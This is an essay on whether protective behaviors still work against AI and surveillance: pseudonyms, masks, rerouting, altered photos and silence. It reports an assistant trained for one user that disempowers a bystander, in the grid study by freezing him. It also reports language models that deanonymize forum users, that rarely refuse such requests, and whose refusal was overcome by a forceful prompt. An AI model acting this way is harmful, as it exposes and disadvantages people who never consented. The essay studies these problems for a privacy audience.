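To cover a longer period, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment at each step, giving later steps slightly less weight. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant in the same setting. Bystander disempowerment is the difference:

disempowerment = total with the reference assistant − total with the trained assistant

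A positive result means that the trained assistant has left the bystander with less influence.

They also prove a theorem about when this must happen, based on tradeoff actions, which leave the user with more empowerment and the bystander with less than the reference assistant would have left them. If the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference does, and the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander ends up disempowered. For example, if ten extra bookings each reduce the team leader's empowerment by at least half a bit, and everything else the assistant does increases it by at most three bits, she ends up at least two bits worse off.

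The theorem follows almost directly from its premises, because it assumes a limit on the bystander's other gains instead of deriving one. In practice, the result depends on how often the assistant takes advantage of a shortage of rooms, not just on whether there is a shortage.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grid worlds. A user and a bystander walk towards their goals, and boxes and walls can block their way. The assistant learns to help only the user, either by maximizing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability and recorded the share in which the bystander was disempowered.

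| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and among those that maximized the user's empowerment, the most capable did the least. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant inferring a goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. Some of the harm was clumsier, as when an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back ended up sitting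 on the bystander's goal.

The range of 27% to 96% is not an estimate for real offices or homes. The grid is tiny, and the calculation covers only the next three steps. Simple route-planning programs stand in for the people, and they never learn to avoid the assistant. The layouts are also atypical because the generator starts by boxing the user in, which gives the assistant a reason to move things.

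A bigger problem is that the reference, which Yang and colleagues describe as no assistance, is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it would not help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box, so the bystander counts as disempowered under the trained assistant, even though they would also have stayed trapped with no assistant. The percentages therefore don't show how often introducing an assistant makes bystanders worse off, which is what the team leader would want to know.

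One possible remedy is training the assistant to maximize the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

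### Counting options that do not protect

Empowerment measures how many different outcomes a person can bring about, whether or not any of them protects her. Suppose the booking system now lets the team leader choose among sixteen colors for her calendar entries. If she picks at random, this adds 4 bits and raises her score to 4.81, more than twice what it was before the assistant arrived, even though she still can't get a room on Monday.

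*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a general proof that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can prefer an interface that offers wide influence over irrelevant things to one that would let the person reach every goal they might have.

A person can even score high while getting nothing she wants. Suppose the system gives the team leader Tuesday when she asks for Monday, Wednesday when she asks for Tuesday, and so on, with Monday given for the last day. Her four choices still lead to four different outcomes, so she keeps her 2 bits, but she never gets the day she wants until she works out the pattern. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens.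 Scrambling which goal leads to which outcome leaves goal revelation unchanged but reduces the chance of attaining any goal to zero.

They compare both quantities with individual power, a measure by Heitzig and Potham. For each goal a person might have, the measure takes the probability that she would attain it if she tried. In the simplest version, individual power is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. If the team leader's possible goals are the four days, her score starts at log₂ 4 = 2. Once only Thursday is left, it is log₂ 1 = 0, which means she can still attain one goal. With the scrambled days, she can attain no goal, and her score falls to minus infinity. The sixteen colors don't affect the score.

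The drawback is that somebody has to list the goals. An assistant may be unable to, but an analyst who has interviewed the people concerned already knows what they are trying to keep safe and from whom. Individual power therefore suits the fourth question, whether a behavior works, better. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these quantities is a safe objective for an AI system on its own.

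Neither empowerment nor individual power reflects whether a choice breaks an office rule or annoys the manager. Both also require a list of possible actions and a way to find out where each leads. A simulation or a good booking log can provide this information, but it is unavailable in most real situations. For the team leader, an analyst could fill in the table after an afternoon of interviews and a few attempts to book a room.

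## Hiding online: whether a pseudonym still protects

The seven questions are easy to apply to the man with debts who asks for advice on a forum under a pseudonym. Suppose a debt collector wants to find his posts because they mention what he earns and what he could sell. The collector is the operator, and the pseudonym is the protective behavior. The table compares 2020, when few people had access to a capable language model, with late 2026.

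| Question | 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does he know of it? | Yes | Yes, but he may not know that software can link his posts to him |
| Do the rules permit it? | Yes | Yes |
| What does it cost? | A minute to open an account | The same, plus care over every detail he mentions |
| Does it work? | Usually, because identifying him takes an investigator hours | Less and less, the more he has written |
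| Does it draw attention? | No, since most people on the forum use invented names | No, unless he disguises his posts with AI and readers notice |
| Does it depend on others? | On the forum, which may hold his email address | Also on AI companies, whose models may or may not refuse to identify him |
| Does it cover data the operator already holds? | No, but few people would search through old posts | No, and searching them is now cheap |

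A pseudonym is still free, and the forum still allows it. It is harder to tell whether it protects the person using it, and the answer differs from person to person.

### Why pseudonyms used to work

Pseudonyms never made identification impossible. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews on IMDb. But their method needed structured data, such as columns of ratings and dates. Forum posts are ordinary prose, so somebody had to read them, note the clues and look for a person who matched them. That could take a skilled investigator hours, and few accounts were worth the effort.

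In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) call this protection "practical obscurity" and argue that it no longer holds. Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real identity or to another account. Language models use much the same clues as a human investigator, but at a fraction of the cost.

In their first experiment, the researchers tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. To be able to check the agent's answers, they chose users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed names, account handles and web addresses. The agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. The cost was $1 to $4 per profile.

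Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the attacker names correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when very confident, but this lowers recall.

The agent did worse with people whose posts were less distinctive. Among 36 Reddit users who had asked for comments on their résumés, it identified 9, again at 90% precision. Many of these users had discussed software jobs in general terms, without naming employers or projects.

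### Four stages and three settings

A web search makes it hard to tell how much the language model contributes and how much the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that compares two fixed collections of profiles. It works in four stages:

- Extract: a language model reads each person's posts and lists revealing details, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
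- Search: the system converts each list into numbers that represent its meaning, and finds the profiles in the other collection whose numbers are closest.
- Reason: a language model compares the closest profiles in detail and picks the likeliest match.
- Calibrate: the system ranks or scores the matches by how plausible they are, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold.

The researchers tried this in three settings and compared it with an adaptation of the Netflix method.

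| Setting | How the researchers knew the right answer | Recall at 99% precision | Recall of the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a LinkedIn member's Hacker News account | The members had linked the two themselves, and a language model removed the links | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Linking accounts across film forums on Reddit | They split each user's posts by forum | 2.8% | 0% |
| Linking an old Reddit account to a newer one | They split each user's comments by date, leaving out a year in between | 38.4% | 0.2% |

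The debt collector's task resembles the first setting because he knows who the man is and wants to find his account. The system had to pick each account out of about 89,000. Most of its success came from the reasoning stage, since extraction and search alone reached only 4.4% recall at the same precision.

The film result is much weaker, partly because the system was given only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places.

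### When few accounts have a match

Suppose an attacker looks up 1,000 accounts, all of which have a match in the other collection. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the attacker matches about 451 correctly and 5 wrongly, and makes no guess about the other 544.

Most real searches are less favorable, because many of the people an attacker looks up have no second account to find. Any name the attacker gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express precision as

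precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, and R is recall. W is the share of matchable accounts that the attacker gives a wrong name, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts that the attacker gives any name. In the table, R stays at 45.1% and W at about 0.5%. The value of F, also 0.5%, is an assumption for illustration.

| Accounts with a match, out of 1,000 | Correct names, on average | Wrong names, on average | Share of names that are wrong |
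|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 451 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 92% |

The number of wrong names hardly changes, but no correct ones remain. A debt collector who searches for everyone on his books could easily end up pursuing people over posts they never wrote.

A careful attacker can respond by raising the threshold for accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the attack on the Reddit comments split by date would still achieve at least 9% recall at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The rarity of matches therefore protects most people, but not those whose posts are most distinctive.

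### How far the results apply to real accounts

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the test profiles were easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn probably isn't trying to hide, and may reveal more than someone who is. Two halves of one Reddit history are also more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

The researchers expect recall to be lower on real accounts but see no reason for wrong guesses to become more common. Even if they are right, precision would fall, because the attacker would name fewer people correctly and just as many wrongly. If recall dropped to 10% in the first row of the table, for example, the attacker would name 100 people correctly and 5 wrongly, a precision of about 95%.

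Real searches may also cover far more people. When the researchers enlarged the pool of Hacker News accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%. Extrapolating to a million accounts gives about 45%.

But newer models weaken a pseudonym's protection, since some can name a writer without searching or comparing anything. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify a writer from a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also identified the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public.

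The model can do this because it has seen other writing by the same people in training. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. It identified none of the Reddit accounts that had not posted in the relevant forum before. A username, though not a legal name, can connect an account opened for one embarrassing question to the account someone uses every day.

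The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper informally found the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It could not identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes named other members of their circle. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the writer Tom Chivers repeated the test successfully with a passage from his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, because the book may have been in the model's training data.

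Whether a pseudonym still protects the man with debts depends on what else he has written. If he has posted only a few times and published nothing under his own name, it probably still protects him from a collector who pastes his post into a chatbot. If he comments every day from another account, one post may be enough to link the two accounts.

### Posting less and splitting accounts

Posting less gives an attacker fewer details to match. In the film forums, recall at 90% precision rose steeply with the number of films a user had mentioned in both places:

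| Films in common | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 48.1% |

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports a similar trend. The more of a person's activity an AI profiler could read, the more it inferred and the greater the risk of identification. Posting less, however, doesn't affect posts that others have already copied. The man with debts also gets worse advice if he leaves out his income, and saying less out of fear is a form of self-censorship.

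Posting little under a pseudonym also helps little if the person writes a lot elsewhere. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the model could identify Reddit users from one comment because it already had their other comments.

Splitting means using separate accounts for separate purposes. Lermen and colleagues tested two settings that come close to this, though neither involved people deliberately keeping their accounts apart. An attacker rarely linked accounts that discussed films in different forums. Starting a new account after a year offered much less protection. The attacker achieved 67.3% recall at 90% precision because people kept the same professions, home towns and hobbies.

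This suggests using separate accounts for separate subjects instead of replacing an old account with a new one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the system was given only film opinions in one setting and general comments in the other. A film account whose owner also mentions their job and city would be easier to link. A new account also protects only later posts, since the earlier ones stay under the old name.

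### Rewriting posts

People can disguise how they write, what they reveal, or both. The usual way to disguise style is to rewrite each post separately, but this leaves habits that show up once someone collects enough posts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on Reddit comments, in which the true author was among the attacker's top eight guesses 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

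Ma and colleagues' method produces several versions of every post and chooses among them based on the whole collection. It favors versions that make one batch of a person's posts look less like another batch by the same person and more like posts by other people. In a test on 250 bloggers, with 16 posts in each batch, the attacker's top eight guesses included the right blogger 61.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two methods that rewrite posts one at a time. That is still too often to rely on the method for protection. Ma and colleagues also warn that an attacker may wrongly attribute the disguised posts to someone whose writing they now resemble.

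Evidence on simpler disguises is mixed. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4o's imitations of particular writers failed to fool established authorship checks, and another in which attacks hid the true author in up to 92% of cases. *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026) compared several disguises on a single essay. Inserting invisible characters, lookalike letters and alternative spellings worked best, but Dilworth concedes that ordinary text cleaning could undo the effect.

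AI rewriting can also draw attention. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 recognized prose as AI-written 81% of the time when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote the text. A forum that bans AI text might remove such a post. Even a perfect disguise of style would leave the content, which the four-stage system of Lermen and colleagues mainly relied on.

Removing names from the content is not enough to hide a person's identity. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 real interviews whose subjects an AI agent had already identified, edited them in various ways, and had three agents with web search try to identify the subjects again. Each result is a range because the agents differed in skill.

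| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal of names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a language model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One request to a language model, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| The researchers' own method | 0–7 | 69.4–76.1% |

The detailed instructions may have protected people less because they told the model what to preserve as well as what to change. The researchers' method first has an AI agent search the web for whatever could identify the speaker, then replaces those passages and checks what an attacker could still infer. Someone who used it on a forum post would, in effect, first be trying to deanonymize himself. He would also lose about a quarter of the detail, perhaps including facts that readers need to advise him.

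Another option is to give false details. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested defenses on 143 of 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. Without any defense, the 12 model setups identified 75.1% of the people on average. Masking names reduced this to 62.0%, and replacing personal facts with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%. Some models noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors. The man with debts could safely change his city and profession, but if he changed the size of his debt, the advice he got would not fit his problem.

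An author has to apply these defenses before publishing a post. Rewriting it later doesn't change earlier copies, and an attacker who has both versions can compare them to see what the author wanted to hide.

### Deleting old posts

Deleting a post hides it from someone who starts collecting from the forum today, but not from someone who has an archived copy. Pushshift archived Reddit posts and comments as they appeared. According to *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), its copies included material that human moderators later removed. Lermen and colleagues built one of their Reddit tests from comment archives that anyone can download.

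Some rules extend deletion to copies. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), TikTok requires researchers who use its official data access to refresh their collections at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available. This covers researchers who have agreed to the terms, but not someone who copied the posts without permission. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms also limit bulk downloads, which would slow new copying but not affect existing archives.

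Desai and colleagues point out that deleting writing from the web does not remove it from language models that have already trained on it. A frequent poster who deletes everything today may therefore remain recognizable to those models. Deletion could still keep the posts out of the training data for later models, unless an archive supplies them.

### Refusals by AI providers

An AI provider can train or instruct its models to refuse to identify people. This could protect even text that others have already copied, because the refusal happens when someone tries to use the copy. But the writer has no control over whether a model refuses, and current refusals are unreliable.

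Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author. Li, Wen and Li saw no refusals in their attacks. Piper met some resistance when she asked Claude who had written one of her old college application essays, but a more forceful prompt overcame it. Models often help with other kinds of surveillance too. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested ChatGPT between March and May 2026 and received substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. The requests were not a representative sample, so the result shows that refusals are inconsistent, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

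Explicit instructions help more. When Wen and Li told their models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, the largest drop of any defense they tried. But the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody in the 143 interviews, while Llama 4 Maverick named a specific person in 139 of them.

Withholding a name doesn't always keep it secret, either. In 37% of the answers that gave no name, the agent had already found the right one during its search. In 58%, it still described the person in detail, for example by occupation, employer and field of research. A collector could type that description into a search engine and find the name.

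Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block these attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. An attacker can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards. Two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five most accurate setups that Wen and Li tested.

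## Hiding and moving in public places

The woman who walks home by another street to avoid a shop's camera relies on practical obscurity, as the man with debts does. Strangers can see her face, but few know who she is. Software that recognizes faces and license plates can now identify everyone who passes, and she cannot change her face as he could change his username.

*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office guide, describes three ways police in England and Wales use it. Live facial recognition scans passersby for people on a list. In a retrospective search, an operator compares a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell with custody photographs after a crime. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone and uses an app to try to identify them. Someone who avoids live cameras can still be searched for a week later with a picture from a doorbell.

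### How a live camera picks out a face

The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use live face recognition:

1. Officers put photographs of the people they are looking for on a watchlist. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template.
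2. A camera films everyone who enters the "zone of recognition", the area in which it can get a reliable picture of a face.
3. The software makes a template of each passing face, compares it with those on the watchlist and gives a score for similarity.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, officers receive an alert. If not, the software deletes the passerby's template at once and blurs the face on the operator's screen.
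5. Trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person.

The police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the footage within 31 days.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6 and found that it recognized 89% of the people on a watchlist. It wrongly matched 1 in 60,000 other people when the list had 1,000 faces, and 1 in 6,000 when it had 10,000. Longer lists produce more false matches because the software compares each passerby with more faces.

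At a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000, three million passersby would set off about 500 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports only 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025, or about 1 in 250,000. The Met had raised its match threshold to 0.64 by then, which probably explains part of the difference, and shorter watchlists may explain some of the rest.

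### Walking around the cameras

A Londoner who doesn't want the police to scan her face may stay out of the area the cameras cover. The College of Policing's *Where* (2022), national guidance for police forces, calls for signs that give people time to exercise their "right not to walk into the zone of recognition". The Met also announces most deployments in advance on its website, though it can skip this in urgent cases or to protect intelligence. None of this applies to covert operations, which have separate rules.

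Planning a route around the cameras in advance is harder than avoiding one on the day. The Met may use them at crime hotspots, at certain events and important sites, or where it has intelligence that a particular person will be present. To find hotspots, it divides London into hexagons 400 meters from corner to corner. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police area. The Met may also place cameras on access routes within about 300 meters of a hotspot. Adding a 300-meter margin on every side increases the area of one hexagon from about 0.1 square kilometers to about 0.75. The permitted locations could therefore cover most of a busy district, although only a few have cameras on any given day.

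The claimants in the High Court case argued that officers could choose virtually any crowded place in London to use live face recognition. They lost, but the judges, Holgate and Farbey, stressed that they were deciding whether the policy left too much to officers' discretion, not whether the technology was a good idea.

Cameras are also getting harder to avoid. The Met mounted them on street fixtures in Croydon, south London, for six months, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports plans for similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Someone who works in Soho can't easily avoid the area every day. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised a watchdog and a law under which police could use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present,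 though this may still allow it on most busy streets.

Under Met policy, an alert from the system does not by itself justify an arrest, a search or detention. South East Londoner, a local news site, reports, citing research in the journal *Data & Policy*, that a person has no legal duty to cooperate just because of a match. This is hard to rely on in practice. In February 2024, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, whom police were looking for. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He eventually proved who he was with a picture of his passport on his phone.

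### Masks and the law

A mask can defeat face recognition, but how often depends on the software. In 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew masks onto photographs and tested 89 algorithms. The best failed to match about 5% of the masked faces with an unmasked picture of the same person, and some failed on up to half. Developers have since trained their software on masked faces, so those figures are out of date, and nobody can know how often a mask will defeat a particular camera without testing it.

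Masks can also attract police attention. During a 2019 trial in Romford, east London, officers stopped a man who had covered his face as he passed the cameras. They photographed him anyway and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behavior.

It has been an offense in England and Wales since June 29, 2026 to conceal one's identity in areas that police designate around protests, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026). The Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. An inspector can designate an area if police reasonably believe that a protest is or may be taking place there, that it is likely to involve crime or already has, and that the ban would help prevent or control the crime. A designation can last up to 48 hours according to the factsheet, but the civil-liberties group Liberty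 gives 24, which may be the limit before an extension.

The offense does not cover masks worn for health, religious or work reasons. It has no exception for privacy, so a peaceful protester who covers her face only to keep it off police cameras appears to commit an offense. She can still walk past a police van elsewhere with a scarf over her face, so the law restricts her most at protests, where she may be most worried about being identified.

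Some American states have had laws against masks for generations, many of them aimed at the Ku Klux Klan. Nassau County, New York, passed one in 2024 with exceptions for health and religion.

### When an agent points a phone

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that the officer can then see the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. By February 2026, the databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents had used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented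 immigrants.

404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* cites a document from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, which shows that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. LawHelpNY, a legal-aid site, also advised in April 2026 that nobody can legally opt out. Chicago and Illinois have sued DHS over the app.

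A rule against declining a scan does not by itself require people to uncover their faces, so whether someone may keep a mask on is "unknown" unless a lawyer can settle it. A mask might not help for long anyway, because Mobile Fortify also draws on fingerprint records.

The table applies the seven questions to a woman who is not wanted by the police and tries to avoid a scan by keeping her distance.

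| Question | Live cameras in London | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know of it? | Usually, from signs and the Met's website | Perhaps not until an agent raises a phone |
| Do the rules permit it? | Yes | She may keep away from agents, but may not decline a scan |
| What does it cost? | A detour, which grows as cameras spread | Staying away from any place where agents might be |
| Does it work? | Yes, against that camera | Only while no agent comes near |
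| Does it draw attention? | Possibly, if officers see her turn back | Possibly, if agents see her leave |
| Does it depend on others? | On police, who must put up the signs | On ICE, which decides where agents go and who else gets the app |
| Does it cover data the operator already holds? | No, police can still search custody photographs | No, the government already holds the images |

More people may come to carry such an app. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that works with immigrants, describes a version for local police that tells the officer to release the person or contact ICE. The group did not know whether any department was using it. In June, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to a face recognition app.

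### Camera glasses and altered photographs

Private individuals can identify strangers too. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system in which Meta's camera glasses streamed video to a computer. A program picked out faces and sent them to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face on the web. A language model read the pages where those pictures appeared and extracted a name, which the program then looked up on sites that sell addresses and phone numbers. The students did not release their code, but every part of the system already existed. The person being identified sees no sign of the search and may not notice the camera.

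The system depends on photographs that are already online, and for a time it seemed that people could protect these. *Fawkes* (Shan et al., 2020) presented a tool that makes small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. A face recognition model trained on the altered photographs learns the wrong features and fails to recognize the person in an unaltered one. The researchers reported 100% success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. People downloaded the tool more than 500,000 times.

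Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) objected in *LowKey* that the tests against commercial services had used a gallery of only 50 pictures. They also found the changes easier to see than promised. Their own tool, also called LowKey, worked against more models.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and LowKey on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. The tools worked against an older model, which misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. The researchers then defeated the protection in two ways. First, they ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained the model to recognize a face with or without the changes. After that, it made no more mistakes with protected people than with anyone else. Second, they tried newer models that nobody had trained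 to resist the tools. MagFace, published in March 2021, defeated even the version of Fawkes released a month later, and a model adapted from OpenAI's CLIP defeated both Fawkes and LowKey.

The test pictures were tidier than real ones, and the CLIP model was the researchers' own, not a commercial product. But their main argument doesn't depend on these details. Suppose a woman alters a photograph and posts it, and a company copies it. A year later, a better model can recognize her despite the changes. As with a rewritten post, replacing the picture on her page doesn't change the company's copy, and the company can run the new model on that copy. Her face will change little over the next ten years, so the copy remains useful. Her alteration has to defeat every model that anyone builds in that time, because the company needs only one that works.

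Radiya-Dixit and colleagues protected half of a person's pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with the improved one. The improved version could defeat one model on its own, but with this mix the model made mistakes only 6% of the time. Even one unaltered picture, perhaps posted by a friend, can undo much of the protection. The tools can also draw attention, since a detector picked out altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

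Fawkes and LowKey are now obsolete. A newer tool may well defeat today's models, but it would also be vulnerable to later ones, and it could not protect the pictures most people already had online before any such tool existed.

Make-up and patterned accessories work differently because the wearer changes her appearance in front of the camera and can try something else tomorrow, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note gives her an advantage. However, she rarely finds out whether her disguise worked, and if someone keeps the footage, she can't change the make-up in it later, just as she couldn't change an altered photograph that someone had kept. The best-known designs, from the artist Adam Harvey's CV Dazzle (2010), used blocks of color and hair across the face to confuse a face detector common at the time. Harvey does not recommend them against newer detectors.

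### License plates, phones and moving away

Drivers can't lawfully hide from plate readers, because they have to display a legible plate. A reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate's characters into text and stores them in a database with the time and place. One sighting reveals little, but anyone who can search the database can trace a car's route from its sightings. If a car passes a camera near a housing estate at 7:40 every weekday and another outside a hospital at 8:10, the driver probably lives near the first and works near the second. Taking another road avoids one camera, but the driver has to know where the others are, and missing a camera along the way doesn't hide where the trip began and ended.

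Phones create a similar record. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records placed each person only to the nearest hour and antenna, yet four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the times and places less precise did little to prevent this. Singling out a record doesn't reveal whose it is, but an investigator who already knows four times and places where someone was, perhaps from a colleague or dated photographs, can find the matching record and see where else that person went.

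Someone who changes her walk home but still sleeps and works in the same places therefore remains easy to pick out. Leaving her phone at home would help more, but then she wouldn't have it with her. Location data is also for sale. *Clearview stories*, by Cushing and Masnick, describes a leaked document that lists smartphone location data among the tools available to ICE officers.

Moving to another town protects people from pursuers who know only their old address and habits. Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner and rents a flat two hours away. If he has no special access, he has to ask her friends or search the web, where a new employer's staff page could reveal where she works. If he is a police officer, her license plate may be enough to find her. In 2022, prosecutors in Kansas charged a police lieutenant with using plate readers to track his estranged wife. Changing her car and plates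 would stop him from finding her this way, but people in flight often can't afford to, and the new plate goes into the same system once someone connects it to her.

People who move abroad are out of reach of most local databases, but they have to cross a border, where officials check their identities. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court records from Maine show that information ICE holds about people can reach the officers who screen travelers. If someone moves abroad after an encounter with ICE, the record may affect her when she comes back to visit.

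### Arrests and mistakes

The main argument for live face recognition is that it helps police find people. The Met has made more than 2,100 arrests with it since the start of 2024, and 24% were for violence against women and girls. In one case from the Home Office guide, police had spent three weeks looking for a man wanted for seriously injuring someone in a domestic attack, and arrested him after he walked past a camera van. The woman who fled her partner might want such a camera on her street if he were on the watchlist.

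In Croydon, the cameras scanned more than 470,000 passersby and led to 173 arrests, or one for every 2,700 people. Crime there fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offenses linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. But without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much the cameras contributed to these falls.

The Met also reports that none of the 12 false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports 962 arrests and 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. The National Physical Laboratory had found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the Met's settings, and 10 cases are too few to prove one. But even if half of all passersby had been Black, the chance of eight or more of the 10 being Black would be only about 5%. The camera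 locations could contribute to the imbalance as well as the software, and Thompson told the court he was concerned that police often choose places with larger Black communities.

Counting arrests also misses stops like Thompson's, which left him angry, distressed and afraid of being stopped again. Mobile Fortify also misidentified the same woman twice, according to a 404 Media report that Just Futures Law cites.

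Wrongful arrests are better documented for retrospective searches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches, after software matched a blurry image from a store's security camera with his old driver's license photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Wearing a mask or taking a different route would not have helped Williams, because he was not the man in the recording. The match was possible because the state had his photograph, which he had to provide to drive.

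## Staying silent: what it protects and what it costs

An employee who suspects that software reads the group chat at work can leave out her joke about the boss, so the software has no joke to find. Silence does well on most of the seven questions. She knows how to keep quiet, few rules forbid it, it takes no money or skill, and it works as well against a language model as against a nosy colleague. Almost anyone can still say nothing, even as better AI makes it harder to hide a name or a face.

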